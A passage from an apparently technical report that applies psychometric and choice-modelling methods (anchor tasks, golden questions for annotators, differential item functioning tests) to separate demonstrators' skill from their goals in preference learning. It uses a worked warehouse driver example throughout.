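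The quantity that step 4 maximises is the marginal likelihood,

L(μ, σ, R) = Π_j ∫ Π_t p(a_jt|s_jt, β) g(β; μ, σ) dβ

where R stands for the rewards, t counts student j's actions, and g is the log-normal distribution. Step 3 approximates the integral. Each student's estimate in step 5 leans towards the rest of the group, and it leans further when the student has left few actions to go on. A beginner in a group of experts will look better than their own actions justify.

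### The Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model

Solving the whole game nine times for every set of trial values is slow. Xu and Ji built the Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model to avoid this by giving everyone the same action values, Q(s,a), which can come from a neural network. They centre these values in each state and then divide them all by a single number:

Ã(s,a) = Q(s,a) − the mean of Q(s,a′) over all actions a′

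A(s,a) = Ã(s,a) / c

p(a|s,β_j) = exp(β_j A(s,a)) / Σ_a′ exp(β_j A(s,a′))

Here c is the root mean square of Ã over all the choices in the data. Doubling every Q also doubles c, so A stays the same and β_j has a definite scale.

This unit depends on which choices are in the data. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of easy choices, with a value gap of 4, and hard choices, with a gap of 1. Then c is 1.46, and a person with β = 1 gets the hard choices right 67 percent of the time. If another dataset contains only hard choices, c is 0.5, and the same person with the same success rate gets an estimated β of 0.34. Estimates from different sets of tasks are therefore not comparable until they are linked to a common scale.

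Xu and Ji fit the model by minimising the sum of three terms:

−Σ log p(a|s,β_j) + λ · mean(δ²) + Σ_j (log β_j − μ)² / (2σ²)

The first term is small when the model predicts the recorded actions well, and the third keeps each person's skill close to the assumed distribution. The middle term connects the action values to the known rules and rewards of the task. It uses

δ = Q(s,a) − [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

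which is the gap between the value of an action and its known immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. V(s′) is a smoothed maximum of the action values in that state.

The weight λ sets how much the known rewards count. If λ is 0, the action values come from behaviour alone, and the model tends to score an action highly simply because most people choose it. In a warehouse where most drivers want speed, P would again look unskilled. A larger λ keeps the action values closer to the rewards the analyst has written down, which helps only if those rewards describe what the demonstrators want.

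The fitting procedure alternates between updating each person's log β separately with the action values fixed, and adjusting the action values by a few small steps with everyone's β fixed. In a two-option task with a value gap of 1, a person whose current β is 1.39 has an implied accuracy of 80 percent. Leaving aside the third term, each correct choice adds 0.28 to the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to log β, and each mistake subtracts 1.11. These contributions cancel when one choice in five is a mistake.

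Sharing the values makes estimation much faster. On simulated games with 5,923 possible positions, the main stage of estimation took 371 seconds with LaMar's model and 19 seconds with Xu and Ji's. However, Xu and Ji's model gives a move the same value for everyone, whereas in LaMar's a move that leads to a difficult position is worth less to a weak player. A weak player who sensibly avoids difficult positions may therefore appear to be making mistakes under Xu and Ji's model.

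### Scale and taste in economics

Economists who study consumer choice call β the scale and w the tastes. In surveys, estimates of βw vary widely between people, and some researchers have suspected that much of this variation is in scale. Greene and Hensher (2010), in *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?*, modeled each person's βw as a random scale multiplied by random tastes and interpreted the results as separate estimates of the two.

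Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that no such model can separate them. They do not deny that people differ in scale, but they argue that choice data reveal only how the product βw varies across people, and that a model with correlated random weights already covers variation in scale. If multiplying by a separate random scale improves the fit, this may be because it gives the product a more flexible distribution.

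They demonstrated this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made a total of 17,020 choices between pairs of routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table compares seven models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to all the choices together, so less negative numbers are better.

| How people can differ | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Not at all | −11,378.7 |
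| In scale only | −10,257.3 |
| In tastes (normal, correlated) | −9,654.0 |
| In tastes (normal, correlated) and scale | −9,347.3 |
| In tastes (log-normal, correlated) | −9,326.7 |
| In tastes (log-normal, uncorrelated) and scale | −9,326.5 |
| In tastes (log-normal, correlated) and scale | −9,323.9 |

With normally distributed tastes, letting scale vary across people improves the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter, which many analysts would take as strong evidence that people differ in scale. The improvement is less than 3 with correlated log-normal tastes, because the product of two log-normal variables is itself log-normal, so a separate scale adds no flexibility.

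The fifth and sixth models matter most for measuring skill. They fit equally well and have the same number of parameters. In the sixth, scale varies widely between people, while the fifth has no separate scale and represents all differences between people as correlated tastes. An analyst who equated scale with skill would find wide differences in skill with the sixth model and none with the fifth.

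A wrong assumption about scale can also distort the estimated goal. In the first model, the ratio of the time weight to the cost weight implies that people would pay about 38 kroner to save an hour. Scale cancels out of this ratio for any one person, which is why economists usually trust such ratios more than the weights themselves. But in the second model, where everyone has the same tastes and only scale varies, the value of an hour falls to about 9 kroner. The second model fits far better than the first, but Hess and Rose warn that its scale parameter may be capturing differences in taste. Giving all demonstrators the same reward function carries the same risk.

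Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain why scale and tastes are easily confused. A larger scale makes all of a person's weights larger, but tastes can do the same. Anglers who care more than average about the number of fish at a site also tend to care more about its beauty. Similarly, a driver who is conscientious about everything would have large weights on both speed and safety, and so a long v, without being more skilled. Sorting people into a few groups with shared tastes does not solve the problem, because a scale parameter within each group absorbs whatever variation in tastes remains.

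Measured facts about the respondent or the choice can help. Swait and Louviere in 1993, and others since, made scale depend on such facts, and Hess and Rose exempt this approach from their main criticism. For drivers, the fact might be hours of training, but this would be a poor guide to scale if training also changed what drivers cared about. Hess and Train give a similar warning about demographic variables. Hess and Rose also suggest making reward a non-linear function of the weights, so that scale and taste no longer simply multiply, but they say researchers very rarely do this.

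Their remaining suggestion is to measure scale using a second kind of data, as one study did by combining people's choices with measurements of how engaged they were with the survey. For P and Q, the equivalent could be a driving test in which both have the same goal.

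## Choosing anchor tasks

An anchor task is one that an analyst assumes works the same way for everyone and uses to put people on one scale. A driving test in which P and Q have the same goal would be an anchor task. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, began using anchors in 1941, according to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025).

### Why comparing groups requires an anchor

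Suppose a warehouse's day shift takes the better route 73 percent of the time on every task and its night shift 50 percent of the time, a difference of 1 logit. The night shift may be less skilled by that amount, or equally skilled but working under dim lights that make every task harder by that amount. More data from the same tasks cannot show which explanation is correct.

Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, describe the problem in general terms. In the Rasch model with two groups, the second group's answers to item j follow

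logit p = θ + d_j + δ_j

where d_j is the item's easiness for the first group and δ_j is how much easier it is for equally able members of the second. If δ_j is not zero, the item shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that equally able people from different groups have different chances of a given response. Now add any number c to the ability of everyone in the second group and subtract c from each of that group's δ_j. Every probability stays the same, because (θ + c) + d_j + (δ_j − c) = θ + d_j + δ_j. If items have different discriminations a_j, the amount to subtract is a_j c.

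In a two-parameter model where the groups differ in ability and item intercepts, this shift is the only ambiguity if there are at least three items and both groups are large. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that one item known to have δ_j = 0 is then enough to remove the ambiguity.

A wrong anchor also removes the ambiguity but gives the wrong answer. In an example from Wallin and Huang, three of five items are equally difficult for both groups, and the other two are easier for the second group, by 0.6 and 0.8. The table adds the assumption that both groups have a true mean ability of 0.

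| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Second group's mean ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Values with item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Anchoring on item 5 forces its δ to 0, so c must be 0.8. The three sound items then appear biased against the second group, item 5 appears unbiased even though it is the most biased, and the group appears more able than it is. Both rows fit the answers equally well. For example, if item 4 has an easiness of 0, an average member of the second group has a logit of 0 + 0.6 in the first row and 0.8 − 0.2 in the second, so the chance of a correct answer is 65 percent in both.

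The same thing can happen in the warehouse. If one group of drivers all behave like P, another all behave like Q, and each faster route earns a point, P's group scores 1.35 logits higher on the agreement tasks and 3.04 lower on the diverging tasks. An analyst who anchors on the agreement tasks will conclude that P's group is more skilled by 1.35 logits and that the diverging tasks are 4.39 logits harder for it than for equally skilled drivers in Q's group, which suggests a different goal. One who anchors on the diverging tasks will conclude that P's group is less skilled by 3.04 logits and that the agreement tasks are somehow 4.39 logits easier for it.

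The softmax model has a corresponding ambiguity between β and the size of the value gaps. In an ideal anchor task, the same action would therefore be best under every demonstrator's goals, and the choice would matter equally to all of them. Agreement tasks guarantee only that the same action is best.

### How testing links groups

Exam boards face this problem whenever they give a new test to new candidates. If the scores are lower than last year's, the test may be harder or the candidates weaker. In the common-item design, both years' candidates also answer the same anchor questions. Suppose each year's candidates average 0.4 logits on their own test, but this year's candidates average 1.0 logits on the anchors and last year's averaged 0.5. This year's candidates are then 0.5 logits more able, and their test must have been 0.5 logits harder.

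In the common-person design, the same people take both tests, so differences between their scores reflect differences between the tests. Moses warns that fatigue, practice and test order can distort this comparison. The analyst can measure the effect of order by having half the people take one test first and the other half take the other first. Exam boards can also give each candidate one of the two tests at random, so that the two groups are about equally able on average. Random assignment can show how two sets of tasks differ, but it cannot be used to compare P with Q, because nobody can assign a driver to be P.

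The counterparts for demonstrators are an inference from testing.

| Design in testing | Counterpart for demonstrators | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Common items | Agreement tasks | Every plausible goal recommends the same action, by a similar margin |
| Common items | Tasks with an assigned goal and a reward for achieving it | The reward outweighs people's own goals |
| Common items | Comparisons with known answers | Every careful annotator would give the known answer |
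| Common persons | The same people perform both sets of tasks | Their skill is the same on both sets |

P and Q each performed both agreement and diverging tasks, so they already provide a common-person link. An analyst can use this link to apply an estimate of skill from one kind of task to the other, although skill may not carry over in practice.

Studies of demonstrators are often small, so they need linking methods that work with few people. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, compared 69 ways of linking tests using students' answers to 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two shorter tests that shared 18 to 40 percent of their content. With 100 or fewer candidates per test, the most accurate methods were a version of the Rasch model and a simple transformation of the odds. More complicated item response models did best with 500 or more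 candidates when the groups differed in ability.

### Golden questions for annotators

Companies that pay people to compare language models' responses sometimes use a version of the common-item design, mixing in golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions need nearly certain answers and the same format as the others. Annotators who can recognise golden questions can save their effort for the ones that affect their pay.

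*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that shows why questions with clear-cut answers help. In the model, an annotator answers carefully a fraction η of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The annotator agrees with an expert with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how clear-cut the questions are. If careful annotators and experts each pick the more popular answer 95 percent of the time, c is 0.81. An annotator who is always careful then agrees with the expert 90.5 percent of the time, and one who is careful 80 percent of the time agrees 82.4 percent of the time. If the more popular answer has only 60 percent support, c is 0.04 and the two rates are 52.0 and 51.6 percent. Telling the two annotators apart would then take hundreds of times as many questions.

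Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three real datasets with many close calls, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked comparisons to judge one annotator reliably. A fourth dataset with clearer answers needed far fewer.

Liu, Cai and colleagues find clear-cut questions with a reward model, which predicts which answer people will prefer. They select the comparisons where its predicted probability is furthest from one half. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90 percent of the time for the tenth of comparisons with the most extreme probabilities.

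They then recruited 90 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each annotator answered nine questions by choosing the safer of two answers. Two of the nine were golden questions, and annotators who got both right earned a bonus of half the base payment. For 45 annotators, the golden questions looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to choose a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

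| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven questions: both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven questions: at least one golden question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Carries an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful annotators from careless ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the undisguised questions. That difference is only about 0.3 of a question out of seven, and each condition had only 45 people, so this is weak evidence that disguise helps.

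The experiment assigned all annotators the same goal, choosing the safer answer. One golden question was how to harvest endangered species efficiently while avoiding legal attention. An annotator with that goal should choose the answer that recommends protecting habitats. Without the assigned goal, a careful annotator who values helpfulness might choose the other answer, which offers suggestions.

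Golden questions chosen because a reward model is confident in the answer can still have this problem. If 95 percent of the people the model learned from had the same goal, it could assign high confidence to one answer even on a task where the best answer depends on the goal. Using that task as a golden question would make the other 5 percent look careless.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also propose showing annotators some questions twice and counting how often they repeat their choice, a check that needs no known answers. The supervisor could do the same in the warehouse. A driver who takes the better route with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 for P's success rate of 90 percent and 0.58 for Q's 70 percent.

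Repetition could measure skill even on diverging tasks, without a list of goals, as long as the drivers choose afresh each time and their mistakes are random. It cannot distinguish a 90 percent success rate from a 10 percent one, so the analyst still has to assume β ≥ 0. A driver who makes the same mistake every time would also look skilled.

### Learning a planner from tasks with known rewards

Tasks with known rewards can show which mistakes a person makes as well as how many. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether an algorithm could learn these mistakes and use them to infer unknown rewards in other tasks. They simulated 12 demonstrators on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator planned perfectly, and five had biases such as seeing only nearby rewards or underestimating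 the risk of slipping onto a bad square. The other six were noisy versions of the first six.

For each demonstrator, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,000 grids with known rewards until it imitated the demonstrator's planning. They then kept this network fixed and searched for the rewards that would make it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on 1,000 other grids. The table shows how much reward an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, averaged over the 12 demonstrators. Every method in the table uses the same kind of network.

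| How the method modelled the demonstrator | Percent of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Learned without known rewards, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4 |
| Assumed to follow the softmax rule | 79.7 |
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0 |
| Learned without known rewards or a starting assumption | 2.6 |

The last row is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Using known rewards gets around the theorem, but so does starting from the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal, which does only 3 points worse than using known rewards.

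The network was also an imprecise planner. For all six demonstrators without noise, an exact planning method that assumed near-optimal behaviour did better than the network trained on known rewards. When the demonstrator was a perfect planner, for example, the exact method earned 98.1 percent of the maximum and the network earned 86.9. But the exact method did worse on five of the six noisy demonstrators. When noise was added to the perfect planner, the exact method earned 8.7 percent and the network earned 91.4.

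This approach assumes that a demonstrator plans the same way on both sets of grids. Shah and colleagues also gave the network a complete policy for every grid, which is far more data than any person could provide. A few dozen anchor tasks could be enough to estimate one person's β, but not their whole planner.

### A procedure for selecting anchor tasks

The following steps adapt the practice of testing to demonstrators. The evidence for them comes mainly from students and annotators.

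1. List the goals that demonstrators might plausibly have.
2. For each task, calculate which action each goal recommends and by how much.
3. Sort the tasks into agreement and diverging tasks, and set aside any on which one of the goals is nearly indifferent.
4. Match the two kinds of task for difficulty.
5. Pilot the agreement tasks with people who have an assigned goal.
6. Check the anchors against one another.

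The table applies the first three steps to four warehouse tasks, with battery use as a third possible goal. Each number is the value of the faster route minus the value of the slower one.

| Task | Speed | Safety | Saving battery | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Anchor |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | Diverging task |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Anchor only if nobody cares about the battery |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Neither |

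Task 4 would be a bad anchor even though the same route is best for all three goals. A driver who wants safety and has P's β of 2.2 would take that route only 55 percent of the time, because the choice hardly matters to them.

Moses recommends that anchors represent the whole test and have an average difficulty similar to the test's. Agreement tasks involve no conflict between goals, so they cannot fully represent diverging tasks. They can still resemble diverging tasks in the size of the value gaps, the number of possible routes, the time limit and the position in the working day.

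In the pilot, the supervisor could randomly assign half the drivers to go fast and the other half to go safely, and pay each driver for achieving the assigned goal. Random assignment should make the two halves about equally skilled, so a good anchor should have a similar success rate in both. Success rates of 88 percent in one half and 60 percent in the other would be a reason to reject the task.

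The final check compares pairs of anchors. In the Rasch model, shifting a group's ability changes all its item effects by the same amount, so the differences between those effects don't change. In Wallin and Huang's example, the difference between items 5 and 1 is 0.8 whichever anchor the analyst uses. At least one of the two items must therefore be unsound, but the comparison doesn't show which.

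Agreement between two anchors is only weak evidence that they are sound. Chen and colleagues warn against letting the scale depend on only two sound items, because removing either one would make the scale ambiguous again. Even a large set of anchors can agree when all of them are unsound in the same way, for example if dim lights make every task 1 logit harder for the night shift. Other methods select the anchors from the data, using further assumptions about how common DIF is.

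### Estimating P's and Q's skill

The 30 agreement tasks can serve as anchors for P and Q. If choosing the better route is worth one unit to each driver, the estimate of β is the logit of the success rate:

β = log(successes / mistakes)

standard error = √(1/successes + 1/mistakes)

| | Successes | Mistakes | Estimated skill | Standard error | 95% range for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
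| P | 27 | 3 | 2.20 | 0.61 | 73% to 97% |
| Q | 21 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 52% to 84% |

The difference in skill is 1.35, with a standard error of √(0.61² + 0.40²) = 0.73. P is probably more skilled than Q, but the difference is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so 30 anchors are not quite enough to rule out equal skill. Most of the uncertainty comes from P, whose estimate depends on just three mistakes. With one more mistake, P's estimated skill would fall from 2.20 to 1.87.

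Quadrupling the number of anchors would halve the standard errors. If the drivers' true success rates are 90 and 70 percent, each driver would need about 70 anchors for a four-in-five chance that the difference reaches the threshold. If the rates are 90 and 80 percent, each would need about 200.

These numbers are much larger than the usual advice in testing, which Moses gives as at least 20 items or 20 percent of the test. Exam boards use anchors mainly to compare large groups, in which individual errors average out. With 100 drivers exactly like P, 100 exactly like Q and 20 anchors each, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 0.09. Even for groups, however, Ricker and von Davier (2007) found in *The Impact of Anchor Test Length on Equating Results* that bias in linked test scores tended to grow as the anchor test became shorter.

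Crowdsourcing research suggests using even fewer, but for a different purpose. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler asked how to divide a worker's time between control questions with known answers and questions whose answers the employer wants to learn. Their simplest model assumes that each worker overestimates or underestimates quantities, such as prices, by a constant amount. If the employer measures this bias from the control questions alone, the best number of control questions is roughly the square root of the total number the worker answers. For a total of 100, the exact formula gives 9.

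An employer who estimates the biases and the unknown answers together needs even fewer anchors, but with none the biases remain ambiguous. The aim here is accurate answers from the whole crowd. An analyst judging P individually from 9 anchors would instead face a standard error of about 1.1.

Adding anchors improves precision only if the new ones are sound. In the five-item example, anchoring on the average of items 1, 2 and 3 introduces no error. Adding item 5 as a fourth anchor would shift the second group's estimated ability by 0.2, and collecting more answers to the same four items would not correct it.

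Difficulty also affects how much the analyst learns from each anchor. In the Rasch model, an answer is most informative about ability when the chance of success is 50 percent. In the softmax model, a 50 percent chance means the two options have equal value, so the choice gives no information about β. The information about β in one choice is x²p(1 − p), where x is the value gap and p is the chance of success. For a given β, this information is greatest when p is about 92 percent. Good anchor tasks for demonstrators should therefore be easier than good exam questions, and P's success rate of 90 percent is close to ideal.

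### Whether sorting the tasks assumes the answer

Sorting the tasks requires a list of goals, which may seem circular because the goals are what the analyst wants to discover. Some such list is unavoidable, because every goal has an opposite for which the other route is better, and so no task is an agreement task for all conceivable goals.

But the analyst does not need to know which goal on the list is correct, and the list also covers combinations of its goals. If a route is better for both speed and safety, it is also better for any mixture that gives positive weight to both. Agreement tasks can still make people with mixed goals look more skilled than they are, because the faster, safer route is worth more to someone who cares about both.

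A goal missing from the list can distort the skill estimate more. Suppose drivers like P also avoid a noisy corridor, and the faster, safer route runs through it on 5 of the 30 anchor tasks. If such a driver takes the faster, safer route 10 percent of the time on those 5 tasks and 90 percent on the other 25, the expected total is 23 out of 30. The driver's estimated skill falls from 2.20 to 1.19, which removes three quarters of P's lead over Q.

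With enough drivers, checking the anchors against one another would reveal the five tasks, and the supervisor could add quietness to the list. The check would fail if the missing goal affected every anchor in the same way. For example, drivers paid by the hour might prefer the slower route on all 30 tasks, even when it is more dangerous. They would then look unskilled. Paying them for speed on a few of the same tasks would show whether they could do better.

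## Testing whether tasks work differently for different groups

An analyst with a set of anchor tasks can test whether other tasks work the same way for everyone. Test developers routinely do this to find questions that are unfair to some students. A preference learner could use the same statistical tests to find tasks on which two groups of demonstrators pursue different goals. This use is inferred from psychometrics, where the evidence on how well the tests perform comes from simulated test takers and from real answers to exams and questionnaires.

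### Ability differences and the two types of DIF

Two groups can have different success rates on a task that works identically for both. Suppose skilled drivers take the better route 90 percent of the time and less skilled drivers 70 percent, whichever shift they work. If three quarters of the day shift and one quarter of the night shift are skilled, the day shift will take the better route 85 percent of the time and the night shift 75 percent. The difference disappears when the analyst compares drivers of equal skill, so the task shows no DIF. Psychometricians call a group difference in ability "impact".

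A task shows DIF if a difference remains among people of equal ability. Let the first group's logit on the task be aθ + d and the second group's be (a + κ)θ + d + δ. The gap between the groups is then

second group's logit − first group's logit = δ + κθ

If κ is zero and δ is not, the gap is the same at every level of ability, and the DIF is uniform. If κ is not zero, the gap depends on ability, and the DIF is non-uniform. The table gives success rates for a task with a = 1 and d = 0.

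| Ability (θ) | First group | Second group, uniform DIF (δ = −1, κ = 0) | Second group, non-uniform DIF (δ = 0, κ = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 5% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |

An analyst who tested only people with an ability of 2 could not tell the two types apart. In this example, non-uniform DIF favours the second group at low ability and the first group at high ability, but Wallin and Huang point out that it need not change direction within the range of abilities that matters.

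### Choosing a procedure

Suppose the warehouse hires 200 former couriers, who all want speed, and 200 former hospital porters, who all want safety. Half of each group chooses the better route for their goal 90 percent of the time, and the other half does so 70 percent of the time. The analyst knows each driver's former job but not their goal. For simplicity, scores on the 30 agreement tasks match these rates exactly, so each driver scores either 27 or 21. All 400 drivers then face one diverging task.

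| Score on agreement tasks | Couriers taking the faster route | Porters taking the faster route | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 81 |
| 21 | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 5.4 |

The Mantel–Haenszel test is one of the oldest and simplest procedures. It compares the groups at each score and then combines the results into a single odds ratio:

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

At each score, A couriers took the faster route and B did not, C porters took it and D did not, and N is the total number of drivers. An α of 1 means no DIF. Here α = (8,100 + 4,900)/(100 + 900) = 13, which is far from 1 but also far from the true ratio at either score. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel completely. If 60 percent of couriers and 40 percent of porters took the faster route at one score, and the percentages were reversed at the other, α would be exactly 1.

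The analyst should match drivers on their agreement-task scores alone, although test developers usually match people on total score. If the faster route earned a point on all 40 tasks, a porter with 90 percent accuracy and a courier with 70 percent would both have an expected total score of 28, just as P and Q did. Comparing these two drivers would make every agreement task look 1.35 logits easier for porters.

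Logistic regression can show whether the gap depends on skill. The model is

logit p = k₀ + k₁s + k₂G + k₃sG

where s is the matching score and G is 0 for couriers and 1 for porters. The coefficient k₃ measures non-uniform DIF, and k₂ measures uniform DIF if k₃ is zero. Let s be the logit of a driver's success rate on the agreement tasks. A courier's logit for taking the faster route is then s, and a porter's is −s, so k₁ = 1, k₃ = −2 and the other two coefficients are zero.

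It makes sense to test k₃ first, because k₂ depends on which value of s counts as zero. If the analyst measures s from its average of 1.52, k₂ changes from 0 to −3.04, while k₃ stays at −2. The log-likelihood of the 400 choices is −187.2 with k₃ in the model and −200.2 without it. Twice the difference is 25.9, which exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5 percent level with one extra coefficient.

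Both procedures can go wrong because an observed score is an imperfect measure of skill. Suppose every courier were 90 percent accurate and every porter 70 percent. Some drivers in each group would still get 23 of 29 agreement tasks right, the couriers through bad luck and the porters through good luck. On the thirtieth task, these couriers would succeed 90 percent of the time and these porters 70 percent, so a sound task would appear to favour couriers.

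Including the thirtieth task in the score removes this error if the Rasch model holds. Because the tasks are equally difficult, drivers who get 24 of 30 right succeed on any one of them 80 percent of the time, whichever group they belong to. But a score that measures skill cannot include a diverging task, so the error can return whenever the groups differ in average skill.

SIBTEST (Simultaneous Item Bias Test) corrects for this. It matches people on their score on the other tasks and uses regression to adjust each group's results for the difference in average ability. It then averages the gap in success rates across scores, weighting each score by the proportion of people who have it. For the couriers and porters, who have the same spread of skill, this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. SIBTEST can also be applied to a bundle of tasks. Across ten such diverging tasks, couriers would take the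 faster route six more times on average than equally skilled porters. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the basic version, but a variant, crossing SIBTEST, estimates the score at which the gap changes direction and reverses the gap's sign beyond that point.

A multiple-group likelihood-ratio test matches people on ability itself, which it estimates together with the items' properties. The analyst fits an item response model twice, once with the item's parameters equal in both groups and once with them free to differ. The test statistic is again twice the difference in log-likelihood. Bad anchors or the wrong shape of response curve can distort this test. Wallin and Huang cite an international study of mathematics and science tests in which a model with asymmetric curves removed some of the apparent DIF. For demonstrators, the model must also allow an item's discrimination to be negative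 in one group, which most item response models rule out.

### Reporting size as well as significance

With enough people, a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter. *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) analysed survey answers about health complaints from 180,553 adolescents aged 11 or 15. The questions about feeling low and feeling nervous showed statistically significant DIF by age, but it was negligible by every measure of its size.

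The most common measure of size, from the American test developer Educational Testing Service (ETS), is the logarithm of α multiplied by −2.35. Ignoring the sign, values below 1 are negligible and values of 1.5 or more are large. If one group has a 50 percent chance of success, an equally able group has a 39 percent chance at a value of 1 and a 35 percent chance at 1.5. The diverging task's value is −6.0.

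Cichrová and colleagues kept these cut-offs and used simulations to find matching ones for other procedures. The table shows their recommended cut-offs for moderate and large DIF.

| Procedure | What it matches people on | What it can miss | Measure of size | Moderate from | Large from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel–Haenszel | Observed score | Gaps that change direction | ETS value | 1 | 1.5 |
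| Logistic regression | Observed score | Errors in the score | Increase in R², uniform DIF | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| | | | Increase in R², non-uniform DIF | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| SIBTEST | Score on other items, corrected | Gaps that change direction | Average gap in success rates | 0.085 | 0.122 |
| Likelihood-ratio test | Estimated ability | DIF that bad anchors conceal | Area between the groups' curves, uniform DIF | 0.426 | 0.638 |

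R² measures how much better the model predicts than a baseline that gives everyone the same success rate. The area is in logits of ability for an item with a discrimination of 1, and 0.426 is 1 divided by 2.35.

The choice of cut-offs greatly affects how accurately items are classified. For uniform DIF, an older pair of cut-offs for R² put only 27 percent of simulated items in the right category, compared with 63 percent for the new pair. Even with the new cut-offs, the measures sometimes disagree. At the same overall level of complaints, 15-year-olds had about an 83 percent chance of reporting sleeping difficulties, compared with 70 percent for 11-year-olds. The new cut-offs classify this difference as large DIF on the ETS scale, moderate by R², and negligible by one version of the average gap in success rates.

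Measuring the size of DIF doesn't solve the problem of small samples either. In simulations with samples of 200 or fewer, most of the items without DIF that tests wrongly flagged appeared to have large DIF. Across all sample sizes, from 100 to 10,000, logistic regression also missed 24 percent of items with uniform DIF and 47 percent of those with non-uniform DIF.

An analyst should report the estimated gap between groups with its confidence interval, and the predicted success rates at several levels of skill. An analyst who tests many tasks should also correct for the number of tests, because about 2 of 40 tasks that work the same for every group would be flagged by chance at the 5 percent level. Chen and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items.

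### The signature of a different goal

Differences in goals produce a particular kind of non-uniform DIF. Suppose a courier and a porter have the same β, and the better route for each driver's own goal is worth Δ more to that driver. On a diverging task, the courier's logit for taking the faster route is βΔ. The porter prefers the slower route by the same amount, so the porter's logit is −βΔ. The gap between them is

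βΔ − (−βΔ) = 2βΔ

The gap grows in proportion to skill. If the agreement tasks have the same value gap Δ, the logit of a driver's success rate on them is βΔ, so the gap on a diverging task should be twice that logit. This is 4.39 for drivers with a 90 percent success rate on the agreement tasks and 1.69 for those with 70 percent. In the DIF formula, δ is 0, κ is −2Δ and β replaces θ.

The doubling holds even without the softmax rule, as long as drivers are as accurate on diverging tasks as on agreement tasks. If both drivers choose the better route for their own goals with probability q, then on a diverging task the courier takes the faster route with probability q and the porter takes it with probability 1 − q. The gap between the logits of those two probabilities is always twice the logit of q.

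The pattern would be different if the porters also wanted speed but faced a constant handicap, such as a confusing sign that lowered their logit for the faster route by 1.69 at every skill level.

| Accuracy on agreement tasks | Couriers taking the faster route | Porters taking it if they want safety | Porters taking it if they have the handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
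| 90% | 90% | 10% | 62% |

The analyst cannot tell which explanation is correct if every driver is 70 percent accurate, because both explanations predict that 30 percent of porters take the faster route. The analyst needs drivers with a range of skill. More skilled porters take the faster route less often if porters want safety, and more often if they have the handicap.

This downward trend is better evidence of a conflicting goal than a widening gap is, because a gap can also widen when one group cares less about the choice. For example, if porters wanted speed but valued the faster route half as much as couriers did, their logit would be βΔ/2 and the gap would also be βΔ/2. This gap grows with skill, but the porters never take the faster route less than half the time. However, porters who wrongly believed that the slower route was faster would also show a downward trend.

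Opposed goals should be easy to detect in people with moderate skill. Large DIF on the ETS scale starts at a gap of 0.64 logits, and two drivers with opposed goals reach that gap if each is more than 58 percent accurate. Showing that the gap widens takes more data. If the analyst knew every driver's skill exactly, about 120 drivers in the same proportions would give a four-in-five chance of a significant k₃ on one diverging task. Errors in measuring skill would increase the number of drivers needed.

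### Working without trusted anchors

Every procedure so far relies on a matching score or a set of anchors that works the same way for both groups. When analysts have no trusted anchors, they can choose a scale by assuming something about the pattern of DIF across items.

Purification starts by treating all the tasks as anchors, removes those that show DIF, and repeats the tests with the remaining anchors until the set stops changing. Suppose some of ten tasks are 1 logit easier for the second group, the others have no DIF, and the analyst removes any task with an apparent effect above 0.43 logits.

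| Number of biased tasks | Apparent effect on sound tasks | Apparent effect on biased tasks | Tasks removed in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | The 2 biased tasks |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | All 10 |
| 6 | −0.6 | 0.4 | The 4 sound tasks |

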